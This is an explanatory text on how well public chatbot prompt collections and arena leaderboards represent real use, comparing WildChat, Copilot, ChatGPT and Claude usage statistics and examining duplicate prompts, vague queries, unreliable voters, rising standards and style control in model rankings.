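Hicke and Tomlinson directly compared a public collection with the traffic of a mainstream product, Bing Copilot, a chatbot that Microsoft offered alongside its search engine. They had access to all conversations in its English-language interface from January to September 2024. To follow people from their first conversation onwards, they excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months, assuming that most of the remaining users were new.

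Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained too few frequent users to study. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore picked about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a last group with 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They classed people with up to 10 active days as low-activity users and those with 26 or more as high-activity users.

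WildChat has no accounts, but it includes a hash of each internet address (a code that is always the same for a given address but doesn't reveal it). Hicke and Tomlinson treated each hash as one user. They used GPT-4o-mini to label every conversation in both datasets with one of 30 subjects, which they call domains, and one of nine intents, such as looking up a fact or generating text. The table shows the percentage of each group's conversations that were labelled with each of some of these subjects.

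| Subject | Copilot, low-activity | Copilot, high-activity | WildChat, low-activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Machine learning and AI | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Home and auto | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

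Across all 30 subjects, about 32% of WildChat's low-activity conversations would have to change subject to match those of Copilot's low-activity users. Most of these are about creative writing or programming. Under the bound from the mix formula, this mismatch could shift a model's overall score by at most 3.2 percentage points if its win rate varied between 45% and 55% across subjects, or by at most 19 points if it varied between 20% and 80%.

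The two groups also asked for different things. By the end of the study period, simple factual lookups made up 49.2% of Copilot conversations and 16.6% of WildChat's. Text generation made up 11.6% of Copilot conversations and 55.3% of WildChat's.

WildChat's users most closely resembled Copilot's high-activity users. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and rises as they differ more. WildChat's divergence from Copilot's high-activity users was 0.26 for intents and 0.19 for subjects, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for low-activity users. Still, WildChat's share of creative writing was more than three times that of the high-activity users.

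People who came to WildChat once or twice resemble people who used Copilot for 26 days or more, probably because they had already used chatbots elsewhere. WildChat's free GPT-4 page was on a developers' website, and Hicke and Tomlinson also suspect that this location attracted experienced users.

A public site's mix of users depends heavily on whom it recruits. The Copilot data give little support for the idea that enthusiasts become ordinary users over time, or that beginners become experts, so that any large site ends up with a similar mix. People who later became regulars already behaved differently in their early conversations, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within one person's history. Copilot's overall mix did change during 2024, mainly because new people with different habits arrived.

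### Software that uses the free chatbot

Part of WildChat consists of templated text rather than ordinary conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson counted conversations as templated when at least 100 of them began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, and the conversations using them made up 39% of the full dataset.

The most common prompt, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a chatty character in a group for players of an online game. The second, with 145,547 copies, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others are requests to extract names from financial text, tidy up lists of ingredients, or check whether a web page is a job advertisement. People had evidently connected their own programs to the free chatbot and used it as an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another.

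Most of this traffic arrived in bursts after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main comparison there. The Midjourney template, one of the ten largest, is an exception. Deng and colleagues had already noticed a separate cluster of Midjourney prompts when they mapped a million-conversation release of WildChat by similarity of meaning. The same map showed more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which had unusual clusters of chemistry questions, although both datasets came from free chat pages open to anyone.

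About two in five prompts drawn at random from the full WildChat-4.8M dataset will be templated. Whether that is a problem depends on how the model will be used. For a recipe website, the thousands of requests to format ingredients may be the most relevant part of the log.

### How far the Copilot comparison can be trusted

All the Copilot data come from 2024 and from one product with an English interface. People open a search engine to look things up, so the gap in factual lookups may exist as much because Copilot is unusual as because WildChat is.

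An internet address also doesn't reliably identify one person. The same person gets different addresses at home and at work, and a family may share one. As a result, some light users of WildChat may be counted as heavy users and vice versa, which may explain why the two groups looked so alike. These errors can't explain why the two logs differ in subject matter overall, because that comparison doesn't depend on telling users apart.

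Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing was less common among WildChat's high-activity users (14.9%) than among its low-activity users (21.6%). This seems to conflict with *Trust No Bot*, which traced the large number of stories to heavy users, but the two studies measured different things. Hicke and Tomlinson counted active days and had already removed the most prolific addresses. Someone who generates 100 stories in a weekend would be a heavy user in *Trust No Bot* and a low-activity user in their study.

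### What people ask ChatGPT

Statistics from ChatGPT help show which of the two logs is unusual. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. Chatterji and colleagues classified one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations on its consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model assigned the categories, so no person read the messages.

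Towards the end of that period, 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. Writing and seeking information each made up 24%. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages over the whole period. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

Programming's share of ChatGPT use, 4.2%, is close to the 5.1% among Copilot's low-activity users and far below WildChat's 14.5%, so WildChat is the outlier. WildChat also seems to be the outlier on fiction. Creative writing made up 21.6% of its low-activity conversations. On ChatGPT, about two thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise text that the user supplied. The remaining third, which covered personal letters as well as stories, came to no more than about 12% of messages even when writing was at its most popular. But ChatGPT's 24% for seeking information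 is well below Copilot's figure for factual lookups, which supports the suspicion that Copilot's figure is high because it appears beside a search engine.

These statistics are incomplete too, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People with something private to discuss are probably more likely to delete a conversation or opt out, so the sample may understate how common sensitive topics are. Still, it was drawn at random from a known population of users, unlike the public collections.

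### LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and ShareChat

The other public collections also look technical compared with ChatGPT use. Zheng and colleagues took 100,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and used software to group the users' prompts into 20 clusters by meaning. Coding and software was the largest topic, with five clusters. Three clusters contained unsafe requests, and two consisted largely of near-identical prompts that may have been submitted in bulk by a script. The rest covered general knowledge, business questions, help with writing and similar uses.

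Programming was the most common use in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a 2023 survey of ChatGPT users had found the same, so the result looked less odd then than it does now. Some of the gap between LMSYS-Chat-1M and later ChatGPT figures exists because ChatGPT use changed. Technical help, the category that includes programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, possibly because programmers moved to the API and to specialised coding tools. Arena use didn't shift as much, and software development and AI still made up about 30% of the prompts in Jung and colleagues' 2025 data.

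Collections of shared conversations have a different skew. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish through a browser tool. In a sample of 1,000, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that explanation, information retrieval and code generation were much more common than in WildChat. They attribute this to people choosing which conversations to share.

ShareChat gives a rough idea of how choosing what to share changes the mix of topics, because most of its conversations come from ChatGPT and its topic groups have the same names as OpenAI's. Among the shared ChatGPT conversations, Yan and colleagues put 34.2% of messages under seeking information and 10% to 11% under writing. OpenAI's figures were 24% for each in mid-2025. People probably share a surprising answer more readily than a corrected email. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different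 models to assign topics, and ShareChat's agreed with human labels 82% of the time. But writing's share in OpenAI's data never fell below 24% during the year its chart covers, so classification errors would have to be large and one-sided to explain the whole gap.

### Commercial products differ from one another

ChatGPT usage is a useful comparison for a general consumer chatbot but would be a bad one for many other products. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, matched conversations from one week in February to occupations and found that 35% of those on the Claude website involved computer and mathematical tasks. That share is much closer to an arena's than to ChatGPT's.

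| Setting | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Messages about programming | 4.2% | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Bing Copilot, low-activity users | Conversations about programming | 5.1% | Hicke and Tomlinson |
| WildChat, low-activity users | Conversations about programming | 14.5% | Hicke and Tomlinson |
| Arena votes, 2025 | Prompts about software development or AI | about 30% | Jung and colleagues |
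| Claude website, 2026 | Conversations involving computer and mathematical tasks | 35% | Anthropic |

The definitions in the table differ, and the broader ones produce higher figures, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.2% and 35%. Chatterji and colleagues discuss an earlier Claude figure of similar size. They attribute the difference partly to the kinds of people who use each product, and partly to Anthropic's figure covering only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

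Use of the same product can also change within months, or even days. Personal conversations rose from 35% of conversations on the Claude website in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A test set collected on a Sunday would therefore differ noticeably from one collected on a Tuesday.

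The March figures may also explain why early public collections were so technical. Among people who had signed up for Claude a year before, 38% of conversations were about personal matters, compared with 44% among the newest users. Established users were more likely to use Claude for AI research and software version control, while newcomers were more likely to ask for haiku, sports scores and party food ideas. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from the first few months after chatbots became popular, when nearly everyone who used one was an early adopter.

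People use workplace products for a different mix of tasks. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classifies 8.7 million messages from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations. The messages came from 973 organisations, about six months after each had adopted it. In a given week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. Drafting messages was the other large category by volume. Microsoft's M365 Copilot is used almost exclusively for work, and people at first used it more like a search engine. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that information seeking remains common there, but that use is shifting towards producing content and communicating.

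A public collection of prompts can serve many companies only if they ask for similar things. In the enterprise study, finance and insurance workers were much more likely than others to ask about financial and tax matters at least once a week. But when Chatterji and colleagues counted messages instead of people, the industries looked much more alike, because documentation, technical work and communication made up much of the volume in all of them. So one good collection of office prompts might serve many kinds of company, at least for general assistants. The organisations studied were not typical businesses, though. Among listed US companies, the median customer had annual revenue of about $2.3 billion, roughly eleven times that of the median non-customer.

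An evaluator therefore has to compare a public collection with the use of a specific product, not with "real use" in general. WildChat is a poor guide to a consumer chatbot's traffic but may be a reasonable one for a fiction-writing app. Arena's prompts contain too much programming to represent ChatGPT use, but perhaps not too much to represent use of Claude's website.

### Language and country

French makes up 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, or about 15,000 conversations. Anyone using it to test models for a French public service would be limited to what the people in those conversations asked. By February 2026, compar:IA's records listed 357,842 items in French. English came second with 8.6% of the total, and no other language reached 1%.

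The French prompts in compar:IA have a different imbalance. Termignon and colleagues found that science and technology (17.7%) and education (14.3%) were the most common subjects, and suggest that heavy use in schools and universities may be the reason. A prompt that a pupil types during a lesson about AI may be quite unlike one that a pensioner types to ask about a tax form. An evaluator who switches from LMSYS-Chat-1M to compar:IA to get French prompts may therefore have a sample with too many students instead of too many programmers.

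ShareChat's language mix is different again, with 61.8% of conversations in English, 18.0% in Japanese, and less than 3% in any other language. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Japan is also among the five countries that use the Claude website most, along with the United States, India, the United Kingdom and South Korea. In all these cases, the number of prompts in a language depends on who uses the service, and can be very different from the number of people who speak that language.

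For the same reason, differences in what people ask in different countries may have little to do with national habits. Anthropic noticed that users in some poorer countries make more complex requests than users in richer ones. It attributes this to the fact that only early adopters, who often have technical jobs, use Claude there. Prompts from those countries will probably become more casual as more people sign up, as has already happened elsewhere. Prompts collected there today would then poorly represent next year's.

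There is less evidence about non-English prompts than the size of the collections suggests. The Copilot study covered only an English interface, *Trust No Bot* used only English conversations, and Yan and colleagues checked their topic labels only against English messages.

### Profession

Few public collections of prompts record what their contributors do for a living, but Scale, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, has analysed its contributors' prompts by profession. Scale gives these contributors free access to leading models in a chat application and sometimes invites them to compare two replies for a ranking called Showdown. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took contributors' latest job titles from their CVs, grouped them into 12 professions, and examined 583,043 opening prompts from October 2024 to September 2025.

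Software engineers used the models to solve problems in 71% of their prompts, compared with 52% for people in engineering and science. Lawyers and policy specialists asked for help with language and composition (32%) more often than for information (29%), whereas users overall asked for information more often.

Professionals and other people also asked about different topics within the same subject. Healthcare workers wrote 11% of the prompts about health, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and only 2.5% of those about sleep and fatigue. Technology professionals wrote 30% of the prompts about technology, but 50% of those about running large-scale server infrastructure and only 19% of those about building and training AI models.

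The professionals' questions were harder, too. Gu and colleagues rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts in their own fields as highly difficult. Software experts also asked harder questions than non-experts, but the gap was smaller.

Adjusting the share of each subject in a public collection would not correct for differences in what people ask within each subject. A hospital could select public prompts so that the share about medicine matched its own, and still end up with a test about insomnia and exercise routines when its doctors ask about surgery.

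Profession may affect the votes as well as the prompts. Using 108,176 comparisons, Gu and colleagues found that knowing a voter's profession helped predict which reply they would prefer, even after accounting for the prompt's topic. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many comparisons even a small effect can be statistically significant, and the test does not measure the effect's size. In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers rated four versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher than other voters did. This may be because the engineers asked different coding questions, since a broad topic label covers both spreadsheet formulas and server failures.

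Scale's contributors aren't a random sample of their professions. A doctor who also works for an AI data company may use chatbots more skilfully or more often than other doctors. But the application is free and people can use it for their everyday personal and professional tasks, so the prompts are probably closer to ordinary work than questions invented for a test.

### What a public prompt leaves out

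Even a prompt on the right subject, from the right kind of person, may lack most of what a model receives in a commercial product. When a customer asks an airline's help desk, "Can I still change this?", the airline's model would normally also receive a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that accompany every message. These might include the airline's refund rules and a ban on promising compensation. The model might also receive the customer's booking and have a tool for changing it. If a visitor to an arena typed the same question, any sensible model would respond with a request for more information.

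Public chat pages usually start with an empty box and no instructions giving the model a role, rules or an output format. The main exceptions in WildChat are the templated conversations, many of which begin with such instructions. Removing these conversations to make the data look more like natural conversation also removes some of the prompts that most resemble those used in deployed software.

Crowdsourced prompts also differ from ordinary use in the material people supply. Much of what people ask ChatGPT to do involves a text they already have. Visitors to a public page rarely have a reason to upload a company's contracts or customer database, and the consent terms give them a good reason not to. They can still paste in text, and some paste a great deal. According to Yan and colleagues, the average user message in WildChat is 1,993 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared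 with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 135 in ShareChat. A small number of enormous messages account for WildChat's high average.

Commercial chatbots also search the web, display sources and create files. Yan and colleagues criticise earlier collections for running every model through the same plain interface, because people use a particular product and adapt to what it can do. Users sought information in 63.3% of the shared messages from Perplexity, which presents itself as a search service. Technical help was most common on Claude, at 17.0%, though that sample was much smaller. Nearly half of the Perplexity conversations and 57% of those with Grok included sources from the web or social media. If an evaluator replays one of those prompts to a model without a search tool, the model has to answer from memory, and the result is weak evidence of how well it would use sources.

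Session length matters for similar reasons. The average conversation has 1.6 turns (a message and its reply) in WildChat, 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 3.5 in ShareGPT and 4.6 in ShareChat. People may be more inclined to share long conversations, so the higher figures aren't necessarily closer to normal use. For some tasks, all four are too low. Anthropic found that when people produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat and in Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. An evaluation that used only opening messages would miss nearly all of the exchange in chat and Cowork, and in Claude Code it would capture the initial request but not the work that followed.

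In the same June report, Anthropic concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because so many sessions are now long tasks that a model carries out with tools. Agent Arena adds tool use and longer tasks to public data, but it still covers only tasks that people are willing to do on a public site.

A growing part of commercial use has no equivalent on sites that crowdsource prompts. Businesses connect models to their own software through an API, and Anthropic reports that workflows for researching sales leads, drafting cold emails and monitoring financial markets at least doubled their share of its API traffic in the three months to February 2026. Claude Code also splits a programming job into many smaller requests, which it sends to the model. Software writes many of the prompts in this traffic, and members of the public would not have typed them.

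## Defective prompts and unreliable votes

A collection of prompts can have the right subjects in the right proportions and still produce a misleading score. Some prompts make poor test questions because thousands of people typed the same word or because nobody can tell what the writer wanted. Even when the prompts are good, the votes on the replies can be careless, dishonest or swayed by how the replies look.

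A defect that adds noise favours neither model and matters less as votes accumulate, but one that adds bias pushes the result towards the same model however many votes are collected.

### Repeated prompts

Many people who visit an arena for the first time type "hello". *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes a rule that Chatbot Arena's team introduced in May 2024 to limit the effect of such repetition. The team kept at most 25 occurrences of each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 prompts that were mostly greetings in various languages. This removed about 8.6% of all votes.

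Repeated prompts bias a model's score by changing the mix of prompts it is tested on. Suppose a model beats a close rival in 45% of the votes on prompts removed as repeats and 55% of the rest. Removing the votes on repeats, 8.6% of the total, raises its win rate by 0.86 percentage points (0.086 × 10). That equals about six rating points, nearly the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

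Duplicate prompts and busy voters had little effect in the one case that LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, checked in detail. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) looked at battles between Meta's Llama 3 70B and five leading models. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates. Removing them changed Llama's win rate by 0.6 points or less against four of the rivals and by 1.4 points against the fifth. Only 307 battles remained for that last pair, so chance alone could easily account for the 1.4-point change. A few busy voters did not drive the result either, since Llama's win rate was 54.1% with every vote weighted equally and 54.3% when each voter had the same total weight.

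People also repeat each other in slightly different words. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* uses software to compare the meanings of prompts from 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. Many repeats came from individual visitors putting the same question to several pairs of models on the same day. Leaving those out raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%.

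Arena welcomes repeated prompts from the same visitor, because one person then judges many models by the same taste. But ten votes by one person on one question contain less information than ten votes by ten people on ten questions. A confidence interval that treats the repeated votes as independent will be too narrow.

Removing duplicates can also make a test less representative. If 5% of the messages to a company's help-desk chatbot are greetings, a test for that company should include some. The same goes for WildChat's templated prompts.

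### Greetings and trick questions

A model can get almost nothing wrong when replying to a greeting, so voters can only judge the manner of the reply. But Arena's visitors also like to ask trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, because they know the answer and have seen models fail. Votes on these questions are probably among the more reliable on the site.

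Trick questions arrive in waves. Arena found that prompts were unusually repetitive in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and that many of the most common ones were versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". A new model therefore collects some of its first votes on an unusual mix of prompts. Famous trick questions are also prone to contamination because developers can train on them. Both problems bias the results, and more votes from the same weeks would not remove the bias.

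### Prompts too vague to judge

The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking is a healthy adult or has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labelled 18% as lacking essential information and 19% as subjective, and a query could receive both labels. Three models then judged whether each query needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 did, just over half.

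For each of those queries, a language model wrote follow-up questions and lists of possible answers. For a request to plan a five-day trip to Switzerland, one question was about the budget, and the possible answers were "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury". GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers, one for each question. Human checkers considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer lists realistic.

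Malaviya and colleagues then compared pairs of models in three conditions. Either nobody saw the added context, only the judges saw it, or both the judges and the models saw it. The table shows the percentage of queries on which most judges preferred GPT-4o, preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or called a tie.

| Judges | Who saw the context | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
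| Language models | Nobody | 39.1 | 53.0 | 7.9 |
| Language models | Judges only | 53.7 | 46.0 | 0.3 |
| Language models | Judges and competing models | 68.1 | 31.8 | 0.2 |
| People | Nobody | 40.2 | 48.8 | 11.0 |
| People | Judges only | 40.9 | 50.5 | 8.6 |
| People | Judges and competing models | 52.8 | 33.0 | 14.3 |

Gemini won on the original queries, but GPT-4o won once everyone had the context. A second pair of models also switched places when people judged the responses, but not when models did. The human results are less certain because people judged only 100 queries per condition.

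People's preferences between GPT-4o and Gemini hardly changed when only the judges had the context. Most of the human reversal therefore came from giving the context to the models, which changed the task. GPT-4o was better at tailoring a reply to someone's stated needs, and Gemini was slightly better at a general reply. The comparison with context is more informative for a company whose system supplies the customer's details with every message. The original comparison may be the right one for a public chat page where people type one short line.

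Vague prompts cause both noise and bias. Without context, judges imagine different users and disagree, which adds noise. The LLM judges matched the majority verdict 64% to 73% of the time without context and about 75% of the time when everyone had it. Human judges also agreed more with context, but the gain was statistically clear for only one of the three pairs of models. Judges without context also gave reasons based on style 5 to 7 percentage points more often. This biases the votes towards polished replies, and adding more judges doesn't remove that bias.

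Arena visitors judge replies to their own prompts, so vague prompts may work reasonably well there but badly as a fixed test set with outside judges.

### Apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary voters

Votes can be unreliable for different reasons. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, call voters apathetic if they click without caring, and adversarial if they try to push a particular model up the rankings. A vote is arbitrary when a conscientious person's choice between two replies comes down to taste.

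To simulate apathetic voting, they took about 55,000 public votes on 64 models, assumed that all were correct, and replaced some with random ones. They followed three fairly weak models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. With 1%, no model moved more than two places.

Random votes add noise, which is why one model rose and another fell. If a tenth of votes are random, every lead shrinks by about a tenth, and a site needs roughly $1/0.9^2 \approx 1.23$ times as many votes to detect it with the same confidence. The simulated leaderboard had fewer than 2,000 votes per model on average, whereas Arena's text leaderboard had about 43,000 in November 2026. The same share of random votes should therefore cause smaller changes in rank there, although models with nearly equal scores could still swap places. Zhao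 and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how many real voters are apathetic.

Adversarial votes bias the rankings. When 10% of votes were deliberately cast for the target model, all three target models rose, and Mistral-7B went from 36th to 29th. Collecting more votes reduces this bias only if honest votes grow faster than planted ones. In 2024, Chatbot Arena used bot detection, limited the number of votes from each internet address, and looked for visitors with unusual voting patterns. Zhao and colleagues still managed to submit 100 automated votes, all of them ties to avoid distorting the rankings.

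Discarding people who often disagree with everyone else is a risky defence against unreliable votes, because when votes are arbitrary it can remove careful people along with careless ones. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to assess replies to questions such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement ranged from −12 to 27, depending on the models and the quality they were rating.

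Zhao and colleagues see arbitrary votes as more than noise. If two models answer the questions that draw such votes equally well, a nearly even split is the correct result. But when these questions make up most of a leaderboard, they hide differences that coding or mathematics questions would reveal. To detect apathetic voters, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at all of a person's votes together, since people who disagree about single replies often agree more about which models are better overall.

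### Two votes that changed the winner

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's winner. Testing every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

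In each of those votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Upsets have the most influence in a Bradley-Terry fit because a vote's pull on a model's coefficient is proportional to the difference between the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If that chance is 95%, a win pulls the coefficient up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one careless vote against a strong model can cancel 19 expected wins.

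The result doesn't prove that the votes are bad. A count of 501 to 499 would also reverse if someone removed three of the winner's votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on 109,892 professional basketball games, whose winners nobody disputes, and removing 17 games changed the top team. The result does mean that the top two are practically tied, so a buyer shouldn't choose between them by rank.

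MT-Bench, which used 80 prepared questions and expert judges, produced a much more robust ranking. Changing the winner required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues think the careful questions and expert judges are the likely reason. But MT-Bench covered only six models, and the researchers also found that rankings are more robust when the gaps between scores are wide. Much of the difference could therefore come from having a clear leader among the six models, which could make the ranking robust even with ordinary voters.

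Close scores also make rankings easier to manipulate. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, were enough to change top positions on Chatbot Arena.

### Rising standards

Even honest, careful voters can change what they consider acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, because the developer either sold a dated, fixed version or had published the model's weights. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

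Harder questions can't fully explain the rise. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length, it was still 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts with no follow-up messages it was 1.30 points. Nor can changes in who votes fully explain it, because people who voted over a period of at least a month became harsher themselves, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later also started out harsher.

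The most likely explanation is that people expected more as models improved. An average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). However, the records contain no prompt text, so some of the rise could be due to a change in the questions that the difficulty labels did not capture. They also identify voters by internet address, and an address may not always belong to one person.

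Choices between the two answers were more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend over the 7.4 months of data from 2024. It changed by at most 1.9 points either way, with 95% confidence, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share fell in the first months of that year, when there were few votes and few models. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising.

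### Comparing scores across dates

Any measure of whether an answer is good enough can fall over time without the model getting worse. If 10% of customers gave a chatbot a thumbs-down last year and 15% do so now, the company can't tell from those figures whether its new model is worse than the old one. It needs to test the old model again with today's customers.

Chen and colleagues tried a version of this correction on 18 unchanged models. "Both are bad" votes on these models' own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. When they subtracted the monthly changes measured on other unchanged models, only 0.19 points remained. An evaluator can therefore measure how much voters' standards have changed by keeping a few old models in the test. A company measuring customer satisfaction should still use the uncorrected figure, because customers with higher standards really are less satisfied.

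Rankings from pairwise votes are less affected, but the gaps between scores can still shrink. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose 70% of votes pick a winner, and the stronger model gets two thirds of those. Its score is then $0.70 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.15 \approx 61.7\%$, a lead of about 83 rating points. If more "both are bad" votes reduce that 70% to 56%, its score falls to $0.56 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.22 \approx 59.3\%$, a lead of about 66. The stronger model still ranks first and still gets two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, but the models now look closer in quality.

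Arena's ratings also need a fixed point, because the votes determine only the differences between models. In a July 2025 analysis of its data, LMArena gave one old model, Mixtral-8x7B, a score of 1,114 in every calculation so that scores from different months would be comparable. This fixes the scale but doesn't correct for changes in how the site collects votes. In May 2025, a new interface began letting people continue the conversation after a vote with two new models, which are shown the previous winner's reply. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

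Two models that compete in the same month share the same voters, prompts and interface. All three differ between a 2024 score and a 2026 score, so an evaluator who wants to know how much models have improved should test the 2024 model again in 2026.

### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Style control is a statistical attempt to subtract this preference, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena introduced it. The method adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

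$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\sum_f \gamma_f z_f)}}$$

Here $z_f$ measures how much more of feature $f$ model A's answer has than model B's, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight the votes imply for that feature. For length, $z$ starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates the weights and the models' coefficients together, and the site ranks models by the coefficients alone.

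Length had the largest weight, at 0.249 for a difference of one standard deviation, so between two otherwise equal models, the one whose answer was that much longer would win about 56% of the time. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were about 0.03 or lower. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena still includes style terms in its rating model.

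Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a broader version of this analysis to 137,293 French votes from compar:IA. They measured each answer as it was when the visitor voted, and added features such as readability and variety of vocabulary. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning. The same increase was associated with 16.8% higher odds for variety of vocabulary and 8.3% for length. For two evenly matched models, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%.

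These small advantages add up because some models format nearly every answer heavily. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On 27 July 2026, turning on the control for length and formatting in compar:IA's live leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the original. They compared both rankings with seven capability tests that don't use votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. On the broadest test, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after the adjustment. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among those 38, so the comparison doesn't show whether their original or adjusted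 positions are more accurate.

Style control may fail to improve the ranking because good answers often differ in style from bad ones. LMSYS gives the example of a mathematics problem, where a model that explains its reasoning writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness, so subtracting the effect of length may take away credit that the model deserves. The same problem applies to headings, which for some uses make an answer better by helping the reader find the relevant step.

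Individual weights are hard to interpret too, because long answers usually also contain more bold text and lists. In the compar:IA data, the figure for bold fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language to their statistical model. It was 3.1% in conversations where the visitor had sent more than one message, compared with 15.8% after a single message. People may pay less attention to appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, but visitors decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

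Style control also can't correct for preferences that nobody has measured. If a voter picks a false answer because it sounds confident, that vote still counts in full. Arena later found that replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adding tone and emoji to the style terms lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's, so the earlier adjustment had left some of this preference in the scores.

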